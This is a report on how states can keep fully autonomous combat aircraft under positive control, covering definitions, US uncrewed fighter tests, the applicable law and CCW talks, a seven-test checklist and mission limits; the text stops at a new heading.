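# Keeping fully autonomous combat aircraft under positive state control: requirements, methods and precedents from existing automatic systems

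## What positive control means and which aircraft it concerns

A fully autonomous combat aircraft is an armed uncrewed aircraft that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States normally want positive control over their weapons, meaning that a responsible authority knows what a system is doing, directs it and can stop it. The term is already used in two older fields, air traffic and nuclear weapons, with a different meaning in each. Whether a state can keep positive control of a fully autonomous aircraft depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

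The uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force was testing in late 2026 are not fully autonomous. The Air Force says a person still decides on every weapon release. But the software already flies the aircraft, interprets broad orders and carries out much of an attack, so how to control such aircraft has become a practical question.

### Remotely piloted, automatic, autonomous

A remotely piloted aircraft has a crew on the ground. The pilot and sensor operator of an American MQ-9A Reaper use a satellite link to watch its video, steer it and fire its missiles. This is still a common way to carry out air strikes. Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* reports that General Ken Wilsbach, the US Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress in May 2026 that Reapers had carried out far more strikes than any other platform in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

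An automatic system responds to predefined inputs according to fixed rules. Examples include an autopilot that holds a constant altitude and a naval mine that explodes when a ship's magnetic field passes a threshold. Someone who knows the rules and the inputs can predict the response, though only in principle if there are enough rules and the inputs are messy enough.

An autonomous aircraft is given a goal or a broad order, and its software works out the steps. Its operators can predict roughly what it will do over the next hour, but not each turn it will make. In a single sortie, the same jet may plan its own route, wait for a person to release the missile and land automatically, so the word "autonomous" describes individual functions better than whole aircraft.

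Governments have defined autonomous systems differently. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons classifies a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. The older British definition, in Ministry of Defence doctrine of 2011 and 2017, was much stricter. It required a system to understand higher-level intent and use that understanding to choose among courses of action. Any system that followed predefined rules, however elaborate, counted as automated.

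The two tests classify Israel's Harpy differently. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small one-way aircraft that circles over an area and dives on an enemy radar when it detects the radar's emissions. No operator picks the individual radar, so the Harpy is autonomous by the American test, but it is only automated by the old British one. An uncrewed jet that interpreted a pilot's intent perfectly but could not fire without permission would be autonomous by the British test and only automated by the American one.

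The American definition determines which weapons need a special senior review, so it has to cover simple machines as well as sophisticated ones. The British definition, in effect, described a future technology that the government could say it did not possess and did not intend to build. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this put Britain out of step with other governments. A state's declaration that it has no autonomous weapons therefore means little unless one knows which definition it used.

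The American test is more useful for judging control because it depends on whether a person chose the target. It also defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Journalists use these terms more loosely. *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* (Ryan, 2026), for example, uses "autonomous" for fighters that the Air Force calls semi-autonomous.

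### Two meanings of positive control

In airspace doctrine, positive control means that an agency with authority over an area of airspace identifies, electronically tracks and directs the aircraft in it. A controller with a radar and a radio does this when she tells a pilot to turn left to avoid traffic. Procedural control relies instead on rules agreed beforehand, such as flying a corridor at a set height between set times or staying out of a certain zone, so nobody needs to track the aircraft. Air forces use it where radar coverage is poor or radio calls would be dangerous, but it requires wider gaps between aircraft and leaves less freedom to change the plan.

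Nuclear operations gave the phrase another sense. There it means that forces take no action without an authenticated order, one that carries proof of coming from the lawful authority. American bomber crews could take off on warning and fly towards their targets, but they had to turn back unless such an order reached them. (Some scholars of nuclear command, confusingly, use "positive control" for the assurance that weapons will fire when ordered, and "negative control" for the bar on unauthorised use.)

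An uncrewed aircraft may be out of contact because the enemy is jamming its communications or because its own side chooses radio silence. The F-22 Raptor, the American stealth fighter due to be the first to direct uncrewed jets in service, operates under very strict limits on radio emissions because they can reveal its presence. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that these limits have made full communication difficult even between the F-22 and other crewed aircraft.

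The aircraft is not under positive control in the airspace sense, because nobody is tracking or directing it. It is at best under procedural control, provided it keeps to its assigned routes, zones and times. It could still be under positive control in the nuclear sense, because a commander can give an authenticated order before take-off that limits the area, time, type of target and number of weapons. The aircraft then acts under that order for the whole flight.

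The comparison with the bomber is weaker than it looks, though. The bomber crew had an assigned target, while a fully autonomous aircraft is given a class of targets and its software finds the individual ones. The crew also went home if it heard nothing, whereas an autonomous aircraft that receives nothing will attack unless its designers have made its authority to attack lapse.

The argument against counting limits set in advance as positive control is that a commander who cannot see or stop the aircraft made a decision earlier but controls nothing now. If an airliner strays into the zone, he will learn of it afterwards.

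The argument for counting preset limits as positive control starts from the fact that no commander controls everything a weapon does after release. A small zone and a short time limit may leave less to chance than a poor radio link and a tired operator, and a limit that reliably ends the mission serves some of the purpose of a stop order. The argument is reasonable, but a state would have to show, for each aircraft and each mission, that the software will stay within the limits and that conditions inside them will stay roughly as the commander expected. Engineers can test the software against its limits, but they can do much less about unexpected changes inside those limits, such as the arrival of an airliner.

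### One attack, from order to impact

A hypothetical patrol over the sea shows where people make decisions today. A commander issues the mission authorisation, which orders an uncrewed jet to patrol a given area for two hours and shoot down enemy fighters, using no more than two missiles. The commander acts under the rules of engagement, the state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. Planners turn the order into routes, boundaries and target descriptions and load them into the aircraft. People make all these decisions hours before any shot.

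In the box, the aircraft's sensors pick up an object and the software forms a track, a running estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. Nobody decides anything at this point, even in a crewed fighter, where radar computers have formed tracks for decades. Then comes identification. The software compares the track with what it holds on friendly and hostile aircraft and offers an answer, and a person accepts the answer or doubts it. The same person, or a superior, decides whether to attack. (Whether one pilot can do this well for several aircraft at once, while also flying a fighter, is a separate difficulty.)

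After the decision, the process is automatic again. Software checks the range, passes target data to the missile and releases it. The AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, first steers using its own motion sensors and any updates from the launching side, then switches on its own radar for the final stretch. It has worked this way since it entered service in 1991. So even in a fully crewed attack, there is a period, commonly about a minute, in which no person makes any decisions.

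Full autonomy would remove the human identity check and the human decision to attack, leaving the mission authorisation as the last human decision. In the example, the time between the last human decision and impact grows from about a minute to two hours or more, during which the commander's information about the box gets steadily older.

### What the American programme has shown by late 2026

The best documented aircraft near this boundary belong to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. A CCA is an uncrewed jet that works with crewed fighters and uses its own software to carry out broad orders. In June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. (A Y in front, as in YFQ-42A, marks a prototype.)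 Wilsbach has said this first batch is for air-to-air work, and the Air Force has not decided whether the next will attack ground targets.

Six companies won separate contracts for the "mission autonomy" software. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also received production options, according to The Tribune's *USAF awards production contracts for semi-autonomous collaborative combat aircraft*. The separate contracts matter for control because, if one airframe can fly with software from different suppliers, a commander cannot tell from the aircraft type how the aircraft will behave.

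The planned numbers have changed quickly, and sources break them down differently. In June the Air Force spoke of more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, raised the nearer target to 500 by 2032. Airforce Technology describes those 500 as part of a planned fleet of 1,000. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* divides the same total into 500 CCAs and 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type intended to succeed the Reaper.

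None of these aircraft is certain to be bought. The service asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027 and about $1.37 billion for further research and development. As of September, according to MeriTalk, Congress had not approved the money and was funding the government at roughly the previous year's level until 11 December.

Almost all the public evidence of what the prototypes can do comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Collins software aboard while an operator at a ground console sent it mission-level commands, which set the task rather than move the controls. Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, cites General Atomics as the source for all of this. If the account is right, one company's software can fly another company's aircraft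 on broad orders, though the flight did not test target selection.

Crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA types in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the uncrewed jets (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot did direct one YFQ-44A. The pilot sent it high-level directives, "leaving it to work out how to carry them out" (ExecutiveGov), and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

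That was a first for a CCA, though F-22 pilots had already directed another uncrewed jet, the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, in October 2025 and early 2026. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or combat tasks the YFQ-44A performed, or the details of its software, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the pilot's orders were. "Patrol there" and "deal with those two" are both high-level directives, but they delegate very different amounts of decision-making to the aircraft.

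Manufacturers describe more autonomy than such evidence shows. After the early 2026 flight with the MQ-20, General Atomics president David Alexander spoke of the ability of autonomy "to utilize onboard sensors to make independent decisions". *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (Air Force Times, 2026) lists the tasks as waypoint navigation, patrol patterns and simulated engagements of airborne threats. Ordinary autopilots follow waypoints. The simulated engagements may or may not have involved a real choice between targets, and the company's phrase could describe either case.

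### Who authorised each missile shot

Uncrewed jets of this class fired air-to-air missiles in Turkey and Australia in late 2025, and later in the United States. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) mentions this only as a similar test and does not identify who gave the order to fire. The shootdown shows that the aircraft and missile work together, but it is not evidence for or against human control.

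The Australian case is clearer. Boeing, which builds the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, described an engagement in which a crewed Super Hornet fighter found and tracked a target drone, and an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft was in charge of the MQ-28 and authorised it to engage. By Boeing's account, the operator was in contact with the MQ-28 and had information from more than its own sensors.

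The first American shot followed in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the missile was inert and the target digital. The official release, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release them stays exclusively with a human operator. It does not identify the operator or give their location.

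New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that a supervisor on the ground gave the order, while software found the target, locked on and computed the intercept. The account of the supervisor is probably right but not established, because the same article contradicts the spokesperson by calling the missile live. It also says that US protocol forbids autonomous release, although the US directive allows it under certain conditions. The target was digital, so there was no real target aircraft for anyone to misidentify.

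Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the aircraft fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay at a digital target in November 2026. The evidence about who authorised the shot is indirect. The Air Force said that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, and its July statement of principle covers every CCA. General Atomics did not mention who gave the order in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026).

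In the July release, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, said the tests showed that a CCA can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is compatible with the promise of a human decision if the parameters are narrow, so that the pilot picks one track and consents before the software carries out the attack. But if the pilot sets only an area, a type of aircraft and a time limit, the software would choose which aircraft to shoot, and the same jet with the same missile would be a fully autonomous weapon by the American test.

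## What law and policy require, as a checklist

No treaty explicitly requires a state to keep an armed aircraft under "positive control". Lawyers writing about autonomous weapons mostly use terms such as "human control" and "human judgment", which no weapons treaty in force requires either. A state has to work out its duties from rules on who may fight from the air, a civil aviation treaty, the general law on attacks, its own military directives and a set of elements that governments agreed in Geneva in September 2026. The texts that deal most directly with autonomy have the least force in international law.

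### A military aircraft with nobody aboard

In wartime only military aircraft may carry out attacks, so a state first has to show that an aircraft without a crew can qualify as one. The oldest full set of conditions is in the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. Under these rules a military aircraft must carry an external mark of its nationality and military character, be commanded by a commissioned or enlisted member of the state's forces, and have an exclusively military crew. States never adopted the rules as a treaty, so the text is not binding, but parts of it still count as evidence of custom, the unwritten law that states follow because they consider it binding.

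The 1923 wording does not require the commander to be aboard the aircraft. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, is narrower. It keeps the conditions on marks and command but describes the aircraft as "manned by a crew subject to regular armed forces discipline". A Reaper can meet that condition if a crew in a ground station counts as manning it, but a jet that nobody steers, and that may be out of contact, fits the description badly.

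In 2009 another group of experts, working with Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR), widened the definition in a manual on air and missile warfare to include aircraft "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" by their crew. An aircraft that flies on instructions loaded before take-off therefore still counts, provided that a member of the armed forces commands it and its crew is under military discipline. The HPCR Manual expressly includes uncrewed combat aircraft among those entitled to attack. Its commentary allows for aircraft that attack autonomously, but whether such an attack is lawful depends on whether their sensors and programs can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, so an aircraft that meets the definition may still be unlawful to use in a particular place.

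Neither manual binds any state. Armed forces consult them because the experts set out to restate existing law, but "preprogrammed" has no counterpart in the older texts and may have been as much a proposal as a restatement. It is also unclear who the preprogramming crew is. Civilian engineers at private companies write the mission autonomy software for the American CCAs, and military planners then add the day's routes, zones and target descriptions. The definition makes most sense if those planners are the crew, but then the commander is responsible for a good deal of behaviour programmed by people who are not under military discipline.

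### Airliners and foreign airspace

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, binds 193 states. Article 3 exempts military, customs and police aircraft from most of the convention but sets two requirements. A military aircraft may not fly over another state's territory without that state's authorisation, and a state must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when it writes rules for its military aircraft.

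Article 8 of the Chicago Convention requires special authorisation for pilotless flights over another state. It also obliges each state to ensure that pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". The second requirement is probably as close as any widely ratified treaty comes to a duty to control an uncrewed aircraft. It is arguable whether that duty covers military drones, because Article 3 limits the treaty to civil aircraft. Military drones need authorisation to fly over another state in either case, because Article 3 separately requires it for military aircraft.

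These duties are weaker still in war, because Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of affected states, whether they are fighting or neutral. The Convention therefore matters most in peacetime, on transit flights and in a crisis short of war.

The hypothetical two-hour patrol needs no state's permission above the high seas, but airliners may cross the area. A state can publish a warning but cannot legally close international airspace, and an airliner's crew may miss or ignore the warning. Due regard then requires a practical safeguard, such as radar that covers the whole area or an aircraft that can recognise a civil flight and hold its fire.

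### The general law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) sets the main limits once fighting starts. The fullest statement of its rules on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which more than 170 states have accepted. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, but the core rules still bind them as customary law.

Attackers may aim only at military objectives. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they expect, a rule known as proportionality. Article 57 adds precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. (The Protocol separately requires a legal review of new weapons.)

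These rules do not mention machines, but they place the duty to verify on people, so a state cannot meet it by saying that its software did the checking. The duty to cancel is harder to assign, because the rule does not specify who must act, and it lasts for as long as anyone could still stop the attack. When a fully autonomous aircraft is beyond radio contact, its attack can be cancelled only if someone arranged beforehand for the aircraft to stop under certain conditions. A state could argue that cancelling was not feasible once the link had failed. Critics would answer that the state chose to send an aircraft it might not be able to recall.

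### Directive 3000.09

The American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons come from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a fuller version in January 2023. It binds the US armed forces and the defence department's civilian staff as an order from their superiors, but gives other states and injured civilians no right to bring claims.

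Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately vague, so "appropriate" can mean one judgement at launch or a new one for every shot, depending on the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how American diplomats have consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", while accepting that people cannot delegate to machines the responsibility for obeying the law.

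More specific clauses require the weapon to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before going on. An aircraft out of contact cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

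An autonomous weapon also needs two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive thus permits fully autonomous weapons and makes senior officials accountable for the decision.

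Four groups of weapons are exempt from review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator has selected their targets. The second is supervised systems that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not people. The third, added in the 2023 version, is supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same condition. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

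A CCA used as the Air Force promises falls under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but it would lose that exemption if its software chose the targets. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might cover a supervised CCA that shot down a missile aimed at it. It is much less clear whether this second exemption would cover a shot at a crewed fighter, because the fighter is equipment with a person inside.

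A national security presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, with a deadline in September. In late November it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had met that deadline or what had changed, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. In any new version, the exemptions and the rule on ending an engagement would be the most important parts to check.

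### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine is the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reporters reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

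The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none. It also has new material on reducing harm to civilians.

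Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This account of the present is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future. A forecast in a doctrine does not authorise any aircraft to attack.

Still, if a person only monitored attacks instead of initiating them, an attack would go ahead unless the person stopped it. Neither a distracted operator nor one who has lost the radio link would do so, which makes this choice among the most important in designing an aircraft that may lose contact.

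### The weapons-convention talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts arms that cause excessive injury or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After three years of work, including 30 days of formal meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts adopted "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. The elements are not binding, because the group's mandate left open what kind of instrument they might become.

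Paragraph 25 of the report covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating it. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this definition leaves key questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network of sensors and weapons, one unit may detect a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which units belong to the weapon. Air combat is moving towards such networks, and the MQ-28's shot in Australia already involved three aircraft.

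According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the group's Dutch chair gave a reading of the paragraph under which the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a CCA with software able to pick and engage targets unaided could fall under the definition even if the Air Force never used the function.

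The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but not if they give only a class of targets and the system chooses within it. The hypothetical patrol, with its order to shoot down enemy fighters in a given area, would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

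Paragraph 36 is about control. The group's draft of the previous winter, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), already contained its main parts. By September, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it, the draft listed:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
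- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system.

In the final week, negotiators changed the phrase about human judgment and control to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also cut, and blames Russia, the United States and others. Some of the substance may have survived. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that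 people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement would be hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can predict.

States read the result differently within days. Turkey, whose Kizilelma had already shot down an aerial target, told the group that the references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase. It also said that paragraph 36 permits autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but each state should decide its forms and methods. If every state chooses its own form of control, an outside inspector has little in the paragraph to hold a state to.

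Campaigners then turned to the CCW's review conference in November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries also proposed negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

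Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. Some observers and former officers want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could block a text. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both treaties.

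The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as enemy fighters. This would rule out attacking a lorry that becomes a target only because soldiers are using it, so the proposal would restrict air-to-air patrols less than attacks on the ground.

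### Must a person control each attack?

Human Rights Watch and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, have argued that a person must exercise meaningful control over each attack, and that a commander's approval of the mission is not enough. Their case starts from proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. This requires judging the facts of a particular time and place, and the law compares the result with what a reasonable commander would have decided. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that software would be unable to make that judgement.

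It also raised the concern that nobody would be held responsible for a mistake, since the commander did not choose the target and the programmer knew nothing of the mission. Opponents of these weapons also object on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, an objection that better sensors would not resolve.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, took the opposing view in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They found no rule in existing law that a person must approve every engagement. The law requires attackers to be able to direct the weapon at a lawful target and to take feasible precautions. People decide to launch the weapon, choose where to send it and set its operating conditions, so human judgement precedes every shot, even if hours earlier.

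In their view, a commander can deal with proportionality in advance by setting a cautious ceiling on expected civilian harm, above which the software must refuse to fire. They thought autonomous weapons were best suited to simple settings, such as a tank battle in an empty desert. They also accepted that the duty of precaution may rule out an autonomous weapon when the commander has another weapon that would do the job with less danger to civilians.

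Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. The 1977 Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and does not fix their scale. If a two-hour patrol with two missiles is a single attack, the commander who approved it has controlled an attack, but if each missile is a separate attack, two may take place without a person having chosen either target. Treating the patrol as one attack is easier to defend when the commander knows roughly which aircraft will be there and when, and harder the longer the patrol lasts and the more kinds of aircraft might turn up.

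The value of a last human check also depends on how much information and time the operator has. Over a busy sea lane, an operator with live radar and airline flight plans may have information that neither the software nor the commander had. An operator who has only the software's track data and ten seconds to decide may add very little.

Positions in Geneva were closer than the slogans suggest. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the draft of paragraph 36. Its summary of the draft lists limits on the operation and a way to switch the weapon off, but not separate approval for each shot. It regarded the draft as a minimum and wanted stronger rules to follow.

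Schmitt and Thurnher have the better argument under current law, because no treaty in force requires a person to approve each engagement. But under their position, showing that an engagement is lawful depends almost entirely on the limits set beforehand.

### From a legal duty to an engineering requirement

Legal duties, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, have to be translated into engineering requirements before anyone can build to them. *Requirements for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems Set by Legal Issues* (Tony Gillespie and Robin West, 2010) takes the law as the source of the top-level requirements, identifies the capabilities needed to meet each legal duty, and derives from those capabilities requirements that engineers can design for and test. The system includes the operators and the chain of command as well as the aircraft. If software cannot meet a requirement, a person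 has to, and the design must get the right information to that person in time.

For example, the duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not what it seemed can be turned into a minimum delay that a test crew can measure. Somebody or something must be able to notice the mistake. If that is a controller on a radar aircraft, the controller needs a live picture of the area and a link to the jet. Suppose the controller takes 20 seconds to spot an airliner and decide, and the order takes another 5 seconds to reach the jet. The jet must then wait at least 25 seconds between reporting a target and firing, unless the missile itself can accept an order to abort.

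If the link may fail, the engineers need a second requirement, because a delay doesn't help if the aircraft cannot receive the order. They might program the aircraft not to fire unless it has received a valid signal within a set period. This would make it safer, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link. Engineers can build either version, but the choice belongs to the commander and the government.

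Proportionality is much harder to translate into software. "Excessive" harm has no unit of measurement, so engineers can only build a substitute, such as a rule against firing when a civil aircraft is within a given distance. Software can apply that rule perfectly, but somebody has to choose the distance for each mission and explain why it was enough.

### The seven tests

Applying the same method to the texts above gives seven tests for positive control. An inspector should be able to answer each one yes or no from documents, test results and the aircraft itself.

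| Test | Main sources | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Named commander | 1923 Hague rules; San Remo and HPCR manuals | Does a written order name one member of the armed forces who answers for this flight? |
| Limited task | Directive 3000.09; Geneva draft of paragraph 36 | Do the limits loaded into the aircraft match an order that fixes the targets, area, times and number of weapons? |
| Identified target | Article 57 of the 1977 Protocol; HPCR commentary | Will the aircraft hold its fire unless the evidence about a target reaches a threshold that the commander approved? |
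| Known or predictable behaviour | Directive 3000.09; ICRC proposals | Can the commander either see what the aircraft is doing or rely on tests of this software in similar conditions? |
| Revocable or expiring authority | Article 57; Directive 3000.09; Geneva draft of paragraph 36 | If nobody can reach the aircraft to stop it, will its authority to attack end by itself at a fixed time? |
| Protected command channel | Directive 3000.09; Geneva draft of paragraph 36; nuclear practice | Will the aircraft reject any order that lacks proof of coming from an authorised person? |
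| Usable record | Directive 3000.09; accountability measures in the Geneva report | Could an independent investigator reconstruct what the aircraft detected, which orders it held and why it fired? |

The inspector has to answer the seven questions for one aircraft, one version of its software and one mission. A jet that meets the checklist over an empty sea may fail it over a coast, and a software update can make an earlier yes invalid. If any answer is no, the state lacks positive control of that flight. Even if all seven answers are yes, the attack is not necessarily lawful, because the commander still has to judge proportionality.

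The tests do not require a person to approve each attack. A state that accepts the argument of Human Rights Watch and PAX can also ask, in the third test, whether a person selected the particular target. A fully autonomous aircraft would always fail that test.

Identification and the duty to cancel have the firmest legal basis, because they rest on rules that bind every state. No treaty prescribes a fixed expiry time, but it is one way to meet the duty to cancel when nobody can contact the aircraft. The explicit mention of predictability was dropped in Geneva, but the requirement still follows from Article 57, because a commander can hardly take precautions with a weapon whose behaviour he cannot foresee.

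The requirement for a protected channel comes mostly from policy. Directive 3000.09 requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, and the Geneva draft allowed only humans to change targets and mission parameters. An aircraft cannot meet that requirement unless it can tell its own side's orders from enemy forgeries. Nuclear forces solved a similar problem by acting only on authenticated orders.

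Treaty law provides less support for the usable record than for any other item on the checklist. No weapons treaty requires an aircraft to log its decisions, and the Geneva negotiators removed the reference to traceability. However, the 2023 directive applies the Pentagon's principle that AI should be traceable, with methods and data open to audit. States and commanders can bear responsibility for unlawful attacks, and without a record an investigator could not tell a bad order from a software fault or a reasonable mistake.

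## Setting targets, area and time before take-off

If nobody approves individual shots, the mission authorisation is a commander's last chance to decide what the aircraft may attack. The second of the seven tests requires this authorisation to limit the task. Cruise missiles and loitering munitions already attack under such authorisations, so a state could borrow methods from them, although their tasks are narrower than a fighter patrol.

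### What the order would contain

The table sets out an authorisation for the hypothetical two-hour patrol over the sea, with invented figures. Each limit lowers the chance of a wrong attack but also makes the aircraft less useful militarily.

| Limit | What the order might fix | What a tighter limit costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Two named types of enemy fighter, in flight | Enemy bombers, tankers and unlisted types pass unharmed |
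| Area | A box of 5,000 square km, above 3,000 metres | The enemy can fly around it, and covering the same front takes more jets |
| Start and end | 13:00 to 15:00 | More take-offs and handovers, with gaps in the cover between them |
| Weapons | Two missiles | A third attacker gets through, and one miss uses up half the supply |
| Forbidden objects | No shot within 20 km of a civil transponder signal, and none at listed friendly aircraft | Lost shots near air routes, where an enemy may choose to fly |
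| Giving up | Go home after a sensor fault, a doubtful position fix or more than three unidentified aircraft at once | More abandoned patrols, some of which the enemy can provoke |

(A transponder is the radio device with which an aircraft reports its identity and height.)

The list of forbidden objects is meant to catch identification mistakes, so it is useful even when the list of targets is short. If the software mistakes an airliner for an enemy fighter, a separate rule about civil transponder signals may still prevent the shot, provided the software checks that rule independently. An enemy pilot who learns of the rule can transmit a civil code. The law of war forbids this, but a planner cannot count on the enemy to obey it.

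The conditions for aborting a mission are the hardest to write because they must cover events nobody foresaw. Planners can only choose measurable signs that the plan no longer fits, such as an unexpectedly high number of unidentified aircraft. Those aircraft may be a raid, in which case the jet leaves when its side needs it, or they may be diverted airliners. A commander who sets the limit at three unidentified aircraft accepts that the jet will miss some raids so that it does not endanger airliners.

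The limits also have to suit each other and the place, as Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal researcher, argues in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume. He argues that a weapon only has to be good enough for the situation in which a commander means to use it. Planners with doubts can name more specific targets, shrink the area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence or move to a less cluttered place.

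Roorda also notes that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the harder it is for a commander to foresee how it will respond, so commanders may put the tightest limits on the most capable aircraft. An air force could then end up using its most advanced software mostly over empty sea.

### The cruise missile

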